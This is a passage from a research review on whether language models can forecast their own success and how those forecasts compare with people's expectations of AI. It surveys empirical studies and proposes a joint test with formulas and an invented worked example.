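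The team also suggests comparing the measured profile with the one that users perceive, which would come close to comparing actual success with human expectation. But no one could tell from a profile with a single score for mathematics that Model B fails at single-variable calculus.

### What it is worth to know where a model is reliable

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses economic theory to work out how much users gain from this kind of knowledge. He compares a model to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks it has mastered, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the span under her averages 6.8 metres. A test that gave each span equal weight would understate her risk.

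In the full model, mastered tasks lie at random along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. For a task at distances *a* and *b* from the nearest mastered tasks on either side, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Using the AI system is worth 1 − (expected squared error)/*q*, where *q* is larger when mistakes matter less, and not using it is worth 0.

The average error is 1/(3λ), so a user who can't tell reliable tasks from unreliable ones should adopt the system only if 3λ*q* is at least 1. At exactly 1, she gains nothing on average. But Gans's formulas imply that if she could see the expected error before each task, she would use the same system for about 60% of tasks and gain 0.34 per task on average, about a third of the value of a perfect answer.

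More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Developers can instead fill the largest gaps, which Gans calls improving *regularity*. With the same number of mastered tasks, perfectly even spacing would halve the average error compared with random spacing, and there would be less to gain from knowing which tasks are reliable.

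Regularity is a different goal from the one Vafa and colleagues propose. A model with evenly spread abilities would have fewer large gaps for people to encounter, but it could still surprise those who expect it to be better at some tasks than at others.

Users can also learn from experience where a model works, but Gans argues that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. A user who has learned not to give a model a certain kind of task may not notice when a new version gets better at it. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a similar trap, in which people who never use AI get no evidence that they should.

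Gans assumes that uneven ability comes from gaps in what a model has covered. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) compared neural networks with identical training data and found other causes, so gaps in coverage can't be the whole explanation. This casts some doubt on whether filling gaps would fix the unevenness. The finding has less bearing on the value of knowing where a model is reliable, since users can avoid the tasks on which it is unreliable, whatever the cause.

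### Unexpected errors that are easy to learn

If people mainly need to know where a model fails, strange failures may do little harm as long as they follow a clear pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such patterns in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

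Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The team had also predicted that errors on easy tasks would lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the estimated gap was only about one cent and was not significant (p = 0.16). For a bidder who is indifferent to risk, one cent equals 2 percentage points in the expected chance of success.

This result is surprising because people in the studies by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux reacted strongly to failures on easy questions. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, so participants who had noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams might have bid less for those and more for hard ones, leaving the average about the same. Bids may also be a less sensitive measure than stated expectations. In a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks did have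 a significantly worse effect (p = 0.036).

In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones. More frequent readers and viewers showed no such difference. Perhaps they already knew that AI systems can fail at simple things.

Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by separating two properties. *Alignment* is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses fit what the user expected. *Clarity* is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it is superb at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet everyone knows what to expect from it. In the experiment, errors on easy tasks fitted expectations less well than errors on hard ones, but the two patterns were probably about equally easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues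 have not yet tested this explanation, but they propose an experiment in which some patterns are harder to notice.

This distinction weakens the case for fitting models to people's expectations. If the user in the calculus example learned that Model B always fails at single-variable calculus, she would stop giving it those questions and get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, even though its abilities would be as odd as before. But certainty helps only if it is justified, and she was wrongly certain when she handed over all 300 questions.

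### What fitting a model to expectations could cost

A developer could make Model B predictable by teaching it single-variable calculus or by removing its ability to do multivariable calculus. Either change would make it 100% accurate on the questions the user gives it, but the second would turn it into Model A and lose 100 right answers. Accuracy on the questions people choose is therefore a poor target by itself, and developers would also need to count how many right answers users get.

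Making AI systems more like people has a similar drawback. If the AI system in the black-box experiment had solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, as people did, its performance would have been easy to predict. But it would have been useless, because every choice would have given 10.1 right answers, while the less human-like system made 14.4 possible. Anthis and colleagues similarly note that a person adds less to a team with an AI system that knows the same things. But a model can match expectations without resembling people, as a calculator does, so this objection applies only where people expect AI to be human-like.

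Bansal and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and meeting users' expectations in simple systems that predicted whether people would reoffend, die in hospital or fail to repay a loan. After ordinary retraining on more data, the new versions were better overall but got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. The team then added a penalty for new errors. At first, this preserved more of the old successes with little loss of accuracy, but preserving nearly all of them could reduce accuracy much more. A system may therefore lose little accuracy by partly meeting users' expectations but much more by meeting them completely. This result is only a rough guide for language models, whose users form expectations about tasks they have never seen the model attempt.

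People also expect different things of the same model, so no single version can suit everyone. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored the training of AI systems to individual users. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and consistency with a user's past experience by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) would give models the human abilities they lack rather than remove their unexpected strengths. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but often included positions that break the rules of chess. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would at least have checked that the application could be used to practise endgames.

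They propose training models on records of how people think, such as spoken descriptions of their reasoning, eye movements and brain activity, to make the models' failures easier to anticipate. Suitable large data sets don't yet exist, so nobody can say whether this would work or how much it would weaken the models' other abilities.

### What is left for self-forecasts

If a model succeeded exactly where its users expected, they would learn nothing new from an accurate self-forecast. In practice, the model would still sometimes surprise them, and they would need forecasts for those cases. Such cases are hard for current models to forecast, because they seem to rely mostly on features of the question that any reader could see. The training that Mineault and colleagues propose might help, since self-monitoring is one of the abilities they want to add.

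Self-forecasts have a larger role if developers try to change expectations instead. Unlike a published profile, which describes broad areas, a self-forecast can be about the task at hand. In Gans's model, this kind of information makes the AI system valuable, but the benefit shrinks as the signal becomes noisier, until the user is no better off than someone with no signal. Current self-forecasts separate successes from failures only moderately well, so they would probably provide part of the benefit if users act on them.

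A user who badly overestimates a model may be too confident to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Deciding when to warn her unprompted would require accurate estimates of both her expectations and the model's chances of success.

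## Whether models know what people find hard and what people expect

To warn a user that she expects too much of it, a model must predict what she expects as well as its own chances of success. If a model judges its own chances from what any reader of the question could see, that judgement should closely resemble its judgement of what people find hard. If it draws on information about itself, the two judgements should differ wherever models and people struggle with different things. To make models succeed where people expect them to, developers need a way to predict those expectations, but a separate system could make the predictions.

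### Predicting when people change their minds

Nobody seems to have asked a model what people expect it to succeed at and compared its answer with what they actually expect. The closest test is a contest that Vafa and colleagues ran on their survey data. For each of the 492 test pairs, a system was given both questions and told whether the earlier answer was right. It then predicted whether most respondents had changed their estimate for the other question. It did not have to predict the direction or size of the change, or the estimates themselves.

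| System | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on whether the earlier answer was right | 18,480 survey responses | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from one task | 18,480 survey responses | 0.69 |
| BERT | 18,480 survey responses | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18,480 survey responses | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18,480 survey responses | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.54 |
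| GPT-4 | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.64 |

BERT easily beat GPT-4 at predicting how people update their estimates, but the team had fine-tuned BERT on thousands of survey responses and gave GPT-4 only ten examples. BERT could therefore learn these respondents' habits, such as how closely related two questions must be before someone changes an estimate. Its score shows that people's updates are predictable from the text of the questions. Developers could build something like the fine-tuned BERT, but GPT-4's score is a better guide to what users get when they ask a chatbot what people expect.

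GPT-4 had other disadvantages. Its interface didn't reveal probabilities, so the team averaged five yes-or-no answers, which allowed only six different forecasts and left many pairs tied. The team also modelled GPT-4's prompt on one it had written for Llama 2. In that earlier prompt, the team first asked for a prediction about people's confidence, but ended with a question that begins "Should you change your confidence", which invites the model's own opinion. And the test pairs were probably easier for BERT than for other systems, because the team had picked them from the two extremes of BERT's ranking.

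The table gives little support for Vafa and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may have lost some of the information needed to predict how people generalise. Of the two fine-tuned Llama models, the larger did better. When the team scored pairs after right and wrong answers separately, Llama 2 13B reached 0.87 and 0.77, almost the same as BERT's 0.86 and 0.78. BERT's predictions were also averaged over five trained copies, which tends to make them more accurate. The two language models that were not fine-tuned scored lowest, so training explains the results at least as well as size does.

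Nobody seems to have repeated this contest with newer models. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a related test on people's opinions rather than their expectations of AI. Participants stated a position, read comments from others and stated their position again. Some models closely reproduced the spread of final positions when given the true starting positions. When the models had to simulate the starting positions too, they got those wrong, and none then reproduced the final ones. If expectations of AI work the same way, a model could estimate how much one answer will change a user's expectations, but only if the user has told it what they were beforehand.

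### Reading human difficulty from a model's activity

A model could also estimate people's average expectation from how hard people find a question. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, people's expectations of ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for humans. Difficulty would be a much worse guide to what one particular user expects, because expectations depended more on the person than on how hard the problem was.

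Models do seem to contain the information about human difficulty that such a forecast needs. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in models' internal activity, using nearly 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. Each problem had a human difficulty score, estimated from students' results using item response theory. They also measured each model's success rate on the same problems, over 50 attempts for two Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings.

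The team then trained probes to predict each kind of difficulty, without changing the model itself. As a model reads a problem, every layer represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The team recorded one such list just before the model began its answer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results: *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … The team chose weights that brought this sum as close as possible to the known difficulty of 640 problems, with a penalty for large weights to make the probe less likely to fit chance patterns. It used another 160 problems to choose the layer, the position in the text and the size of the penalty, then tested the finished probe on 2,975 new problems.

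The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and true values. For comparison, it includes a simple method based only on which words a problem contains, with no language model.

| What is predicted, and how | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
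| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty was much easier to predict from a model's activity than the model's own success rate, largely because a problem's wording indicates how hard people will find it. The words alone gave a correlation of at least 0.72, and the probes added between 0.09 and 0.15. Measurement also contributes to the gap, since five attempts give only a rough success rate and a model that solves nearly every problem leaves the probe few differences to predict. This may explain part of the drop in GPT-OSS's probe scores at higher reasoning settings, though the Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and still reached only 0.64.

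With more reasoning, which problems were hard for the model also became less similar to which were hard for people. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predicted difficulty for GPT-OSS fell from about 0.65 on the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 on the high one. On every setting, the probe was better than human difficulty at predicting whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right. A user who judges GPT-OSS by what people find hard would therefore predict its success less accurately than the probe, and her expectations would match the model less well as it reasoned for longer.

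This result supports the view that models contain useful information about their own success, but it doesn't show that the information is privileged. The probe had learned from the model's past results, while the human difficulty scores contained no information about any model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether another model's activity would predict success equally well. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with smaller models and different mathematics questions, and found that it did.

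Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS wrote more reasoning on problems people find hard. They argue that this length follows human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failing. But GPT-OSS also wrote more on problems it was more likely to get wrong, so the length could follow either human difficulty or the model's chance of failing.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) had reported similar results for human difficulty across 60 models. Correlations on AMC problems reached 0.88 and tended to be higher in larger models. On school word problems, whose difficulty scores came from other language models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58. Because the two sets contained different problems, the gap could have come from the problems rather than the kind of difficulty. The 2026 experiment removed this doubt by using the same problems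 for both kinds.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether this information affects what a model does, by shifting a small Qwen model's activity along the direction their probe had found while the model solved problems. Its accuracy rose when they pushed towards "easy", and mostly fell on medium and hard problems when they pushed towards "hard". This suggests the model's behaviour depends on that direction in some way. But in the example they show, the model without any push repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, so the push towards "easy" may have helped mainly by preventing such breakdowns.

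### Asking models how hard exam questions are

When researchers ask models directly, the answers contain much less information about human difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams that students had taken. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the difficulty for students was 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for a medical licensing exam (0.13). GPT-5 had a lower correlation (0.34) than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44).

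The models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with how hard the questions were for students. People and models can evidently read the same question and judge its difficulty differently. So even if models base their self-forecasts only on what any reader could see, as sceptics argue, those forecasts may differ from a user's.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models' ratings reflected their own difficulties instead of students' by checking whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUROC was only 0.56, so the ratings barely followed the models' own failures either. The team concludes that models can't predict their own limitations. But the models weren't predicting their own success, because the prompt asked about difficulty for students and included the right answer. A model that could predict which questions it would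 fail need not rate them as hard for students.

The team also estimated how hard each question was for language models by treating the 21 models as a class of students. This machine difficulty correlated with student difficulty at 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam. The average over the four exams is 0.28, the same as for the models' ratings, although Li and colleagues describe machine difficulty as even worse. Asking a typical model which questions students find hard thus predicted student difficulty about as well as checking which questions models get wrong.

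Models and students differed mainly on questions that students found hard. In the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. In the easiest third, the share of questions that most models failed was at most 1.3% on any exam. Someone who expected models to struggle with the same questions as students would therefore often have been too pessimistic on these exams and seldom too optimistic. Failures on tasks that people find easy do the most damage to users who trust their expectations, but such failures seem to be rare on standard exam questions.

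In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models up to GPT-5.4 to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 correctly labeled under 5% of the hard questions and labeled 57% of them easy, while GPT-5 labeled none of them hard. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge": nearly every question is easy for the models, so they fail to identify the ones students struggle with.

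The newer models were better at ranking questions than at labelling them. The rank correlations for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.40 and 0.48, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50 with standard settings. These models put the questions in a partly correct order, but their ratings were too low overall. Similarly, a model's forecasts of its own success can rank tasks well but be too optimistic about all of them.

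GPT-5's labels got worse when it reasoned more. Wang and colleagues scored agreement using weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises a two-step error more than a one-step error. GPT-5 scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning and about 0.2 with medium or high reasoning. In a separate test, asking it to respond as a weak student raised its score from 0.14 to 0.43.

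Training on labelled questions helped less here than in the contest to predict belief updates. The best fine-tuned model, ConvBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 0.63, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 without any examples. Changing the setting that controls the randomness of GPT-4.1's replies moved its score by 0.13, more than twice the gap between the two models.

### How a model can contain information that its answers leave out

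A probe and a stated answer both depend on the model's internal activity, but they use it differently. Suppose that activity includes two numbers, *x*, which reflects how many steps a problem takes, and *y*, which reflects how unusual its method is, and that the share of students who fail is 0.1*x* + 0.1*y*. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, 30% of students fail, and if *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, 80% fail. A researcher who has students' results for a few hundred problems can use a probe to recover this rule and rank new problems by difficulty almost perfectly.

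The model's reply depends on different weights, which it learned by predicting text and by giving answers that its developers rewarded. That training may not have taught it to add *x* and *y* and report the sum as a failure rate. If its reply depends mostly on whether the solution looks obvious to it, it will rate both problems as easy, even though its internal activity still distinguishes them.

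Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Take Out Your Calculators* how much models' estimates of difficulty can depend on how the question is asked. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national test of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They first asked ten freely available models what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. The correlations with the true percentages were close to zero (−0.14 to 0.14), and GPT-4o did no better.

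The team then had the same models answer each question 300 times, each time playing a student at one of four skill levels. It used the share of right answers to estimate how many real students would succeed. For Gemma-2-9b, a fairly small model, these estimates correlated with real results at 0.61 to 0.74, depending on the grade. Combining three Gemma models raised the correlations to between 0.75 and 0.82, although the team had chosen those three because they did well on the same questions.

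These models could evidently produce information about human difficulty that was missing from their direct answers, but they may not have known it as a fact about students. Models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better than stronger ones did, so some of the simulated mistakes probably came from the models' own trouble with the questions. The models were also much better at estimating how many students would fail than at reproducing the mistakes students made. The simulated class's most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 25% to 33% for picking a wrong option at random.

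Even direct questions give different results depending on their form. The models Li and colleagues tested rated the difficulty of SAT mathematics questions with an average correlation of 0.41, while those Acquaye and colleagues asked for a percentage did no better than chance. The two studies also used different exams and mostly different models, and Li and colleagues supplied the right answers, so no single factor explains the gap.

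The difference between 0.83–0.87 for probes and 0.28 for stated ratings doesn't measure how much of the information about difficulty in a model is missing from its stated ratings. The probes were trained on hundreds of problems with known difficulty, while the models that rated exam questions were given no examples. Neither team compared a probe with the same model's stated ratings on the same questions. Still, the role-play results make it likely that a model will sometimes predict people's expectations poorly because of how the user asked, not because it lacks the information.

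### People's confidence in themselves

Several studies compare a model's confidence in itself with people's confidence in themselves. This comparison doesn't test whether the model's self-forecasts match what people expect of the model. Suppose a user thinks she has a 30% chance of translating a sentence correctly and that a model has a 95% chance. If the model's self-forecast is also 95%, it matches her expectation of the model but is far from her confidence in herself.

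Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared three models with people from a 2008 psychology experiment. The people underestimated their scores on easy quizzes and overestimated them on hard ones. The models did the same, but their estimates varied less with difficulty. The models and the people answered different questions, which could account for some of this difference.

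The comparison between two ways of asking the models is more reliable. Xu and colleagues asked the models to estimate their score on ten science questions, either after answering them or in a separate request without answering them. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, the calibration error was 25 percentage points after answering and 14 without answering for Llama 3 70B, 39 and 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 18 and 13 for GPT-4o. But on college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its error was 17 points without answering and 5 after answering.

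The team also told the models to answer as an expert or a layperson. The models' estimates of their own success rose when they answered as experts and fell when they answered as laypeople, though their accuracy hardly changed. The estimates were therefore poor predictions of performance, but they matched what most people would expect of experts and laypeople. A model may have learned common expectations about AI systems from its training text in the same way, and may repeat them when asked how well it will do.

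How models compare with people depends on the task. In the first experiment by Cash and colleagues, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the winners of American football games, then estimated how many of their predictions would prove right. People got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. ChatGPT's weekly estimates were off by 9 points on average, compared with 16 for people, but it made only nine of them. Bard's successor, Gemini, estimated its own success far less accurately in the team's drawing game. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that Gemini predicted about 10 correct guesses out of 20, made fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had made more than 14.

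Sun, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, 2025) gave people and models the same questions, which makes their comparison the most useful of these. The yes-or-no questions required some reasoning, and a program generated them so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70%. All five models were much more overconfident, overestimating their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

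The correlation between people's average confidence on a question and the models' was only 0.082, so people and models tended to be unsure about different questions. If people expect models to struggle with the questions they find hard themselves, those expectations might match the models' confidence just as poorly. That would count against the idea that both follow the same visible features of a question. But Sun and colleagues didn't ask people what they expected of the models, and the models gave their confidence along with their answers rather than beforehand. Each person also answered only ten of the 2,000 questions, so the averages for single questions may be noisy, which would lower the correlation.

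In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer, either alone or with the model's confidence. People's accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points in both cases, with no significant difference between them. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

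### What people want from an answer

Some research uses "expectation" to mean the qualities a user hopes to find in an answer. These hopes don't show how likely she thinks the model is to succeed, because she can want a short, practical reply and doubt that she will get one.

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied these wishes in real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers treated users' follow-up corrections and further requests as signs of what the first answer had lacked. This gave 34,876 wishes from 12,000 conversations. Six models then answered the original requests, and GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5 how well each answer met the user's wishes. GPT-4o's own answers scored highest, averaging only 2.72.

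The team also asked models to predict the wishes from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses per conversation, the best model found only a limited share of them. The task is hard partly because the team chose only wishes that an earlier answer had failed to meet, which excludes everything that ChatGPT had already guessed correctly.

People also expect different things from AI systems than from one another. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), people judged what kind of response to the same message someone would expect from a human or from an AI system. For one set of messages, 94% expected emotional support or reassurance from a human, while 58% expected it from an AI system. They expected more information and practical help from the AI system. A model that has learned mostly from conversations between people could therefore offer more reassurance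 than its users expect.

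## How to test agreement on the same questions

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have asked both people and a language model to predict that model's success on the same questions, though a few experiments come close. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, notes that some researchers have called for more formal comparisons with people.

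The closest study is *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models and a group of subject experts 405 tasks that involved predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts got about 20% of the tasks right, and the models between 14% and 26%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' success than the models' own ratings, because the models did better on tasks that experts had rated as more feasible and less difficult.

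That counts against self-forecasts for this kind of task, but it doesn't show what the experts expected of the models. An expert who thinks a result can't be predicted might still expect a model to predict it correctly, or the reverse. The models also gave their ratings along with their answers rather than before. If overall accuracy was 20% and no group fell below 5%, the 80% figure covers at most a fifth of the tasks.

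In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people estimated the probability that a model was right, but only after reading its answer. Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online game in which people forecast GPT-4's success on each question. According to *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how predictable models' scores are, players did only marginally better than random guessing. The game did not include GPT-4's own forecasts. Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, but each person and model judged only their own answers.

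The rest of this section describes a proposed joint test. Each step uses a published method, but nobody has yet run the whole test.

### Choosing the questions

Each item pairs a target question, whose outcome everyone forecasts, with another question that supplies the evidence. The design comes from the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

A joint test should include question pairs from the middle of BERT's ranking, where it is less obvious whether one answer bears on the other. The test pairs in that survey came from the two extremes of the ranking, so a model could do well just by telling related questions from unrelated ones.

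The test should also include many questions that are hard for people and easy for the model, or the other way round. When a question is easy for both, a high self-forecast will match a high human expectation, and we learn little about either from the match. Moran and Whiting found that the relationship between models' confidence and their performance collapsed once they removed the questions that all the models agreed on.

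The word puzzles that people miss are not always the ones that models miss. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and couldn't find a single cause. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse in puzzles where the solver must find words that fit spelling rules. On average, 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time.

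When researchers choose questions based on only a few attempts, some will look harder than they are. A model that solves a question half the time will fail five attempts in a row about 3% of the time, so a large pool will contain many questions that look impossible for the model but aren't. The error is more likely with only three human judgments. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people will all miss it one time in eight. Researchers can avoid this error by using one batch of attempts to choose the questions and a new batch to score the forecasts.

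The questions must also be new to the model. If the answers were in its training data, its success will reflect memory, which people have no reason to expect. Sehwag and colleagues used only experiments published after March 2025 and turned off web search. Lugoloobi and colleagues split their programming problems by each model's release date. The human data should be new too. Vafa and colleagues released all their survey responses, so a recent model may have trained on them, and its apparent insight into people's expectations could come from memory.

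### Collecting the forecasts

To estimate the actual success rate, researchers have the model attempt each target *K* times in separate sessions. The standard error of this estimate is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*K*), where *a* is the true rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with five attempts and 0.07 with 50. The attempts should use the settings that the forecasts are about and leave out the evidence question, since seeing a solved example could change the model's performance.

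People then estimate the model's chance of success on the target question and see its answer to the evidence question before estimating again. Unlike participants in the Vafa survey, they need to know which model they are judging, or their expectations and the model's self-forecasts will be about different things. They should also be told whether the answer they saw was right. Otherwise a model that can check the answer has better evidence than a person who can't.

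Some participants should give only the second estimate. People who have just written down 70% may repeat it to seem consistent, and comparing their answers with those of people who never gave a first estimate would show whether they do. Participants should also earn more for accurate forecasts, as in the experiment reported in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). Their pay could be based on the Brier score. In simulated tasks run by Biswas and colleagues, stated expectations were the best predictor of whether people handed over a decision, so they are worth measuring carefully.

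Next, the model makes its self-forecast in a fresh session that contains none of its attempts at the target. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) similarly had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam in a separate request that told them not to solve the task. The models recognised the very hardest tasks, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked their success. In the joint test, the model gives a probability instead of a difficulty rating, once without the evidence and once with exactly the text that people saw. For short questions, researchers also have to switch off hidden reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did.

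The model should forecast people's expectations in another fresh session, since it might simply repeat its first number if it gave both forecasts in one session. A suitable question would be, "What average probability of success did people give this model after seeing this answer?" The prompt should describe the participants and include what they were told, since students and retired engineers may expect different things.

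### The formulas

For target *i*, let *aᵢ* be the actual success rate, *hᵢ* the average human expectation, *mᵢ* the self-forecast and *eᵢ* the expectation forecast, with *n* targets in all. Unless marked otherwise, forecasts are those made after the evidence. The correlation *r*(*x*, *y*) is Pearson's:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are averages. The main measures are then:

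- Agreement on levels: the average gap (1/*n*) Σ|*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*|, and *r*(*m*, *h*)
- Agreement on belief updates: *r*(Δ*m*, Δ*h*), where Δ is the change in a forecast after the evidence
- Accuracy: the average error (1/*n*) Σ|*mᵢ* − *aᵢ*|, and *r*(*m*, *a*), with the same for people
- Correlation of errors: *r*(*m* − *a*, *h* − *a*)
- Accuracy of the expectation forecast: (1/*n*) Σ|*eᵢ* − *hᵢ*|, and *r*(*e*, *h*)

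Kelly and colleagues separated perceived ability from perceived difficulty. Their method would show whether the model's predictions and people's expectations differ on how good the model is or on which questions are hard.

Belief updates also need to be checked against the model's actual success, *aᵢ*. Evidence changes the forecast but not the model, so a useful update brings the forecast closer to *aᵢ*. The improvement is |*before* − *aᵢ*| − |*after* − *aᵢ*|, which is negative when the evidence made the forecast less accurate.

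### Four questions and two models

Suppose two models, A and B, have the same success rates on four questions, and people expect the same of both. The models differ only in their predictions of their own success. All the numbers are invented.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
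| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

People are roughly right about the first and last questions. They doubt that the models will get question 2 right, though both nearly always do, and they trust the models on question 3, which both usually get wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Average gap from people | 0.05 | 0.21 |
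| Correlation with actual success | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Average error | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of errors with people's errors | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Model A agrees very closely with people, but its average error is 0.30, the same as theirs, and it repeats their worst mistake, on question 3. Model B disagrees with people mainly on questions 2 and 3, where they are wrong, so a user would learn much more from B.

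In the last row, B's errors correlate with people's at 0.93, almost as strongly as A's do, even though B is far more accurate. This can happen because correlation ignores the size of errors, and B's are small. The correlation is also high because anyone whose forecasts are less extreme than the actual success rates will be too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones. Even forecasting 0.55 for every question, which requires no knowledge of the individual questions, would produce errors that correlate with people's at 0.77.

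To adjust for this, researchers can fit the self-forecasts to human expectation and actual success together:

*mᵢ* = constant + *u* × *hᵢ* + *v* × *aᵢ*

The weight *u* measures how much the self-forecast changes with human expectation when actual success stays the same, and *v* measures how much it changes with actual success when human expectation stays the same. The best-fitting weights are *u* = 0.80 and *v* = 0.03 for model A, and *u* = 0.15 and *v* = 0.66 for model B. Both weights are zero for the forecaster that always says 0.55. These weights separate the two models much better than the correlation of errors does, though a real test would need far more than four questions to estimate them.

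Correlated errors still matter to anyone who combines forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on models as forecasters has focused on accuracy, although crowds lose accuracy when their members make the same mistakes. Averaging people's expectations with A's forecasts leaves their average error at 0.30, while averaging them with B's lowers it to 0.21.

With real data, the correlation of errors has another source of bias. The measured success rate is a little too high or too low, so subtracting it from both forecasts gives them a shared error that neither forecaster made. Researchers can remove this bias by splitting the attempts in half and using one half to calculate people's errors and the other to calculate the model's.

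A model's updates, like its levels, can match people's without being accurate. Suppose that a right answer to a similar question raised people's expectation for question 3 from 0.60 to 0.80 and A's self-forecast from 0.65 to 0.80, while B's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. A and people updated in the same direction, away from the true rate of 0.20, while B moved slightly towards it.

### How far people agree with one another

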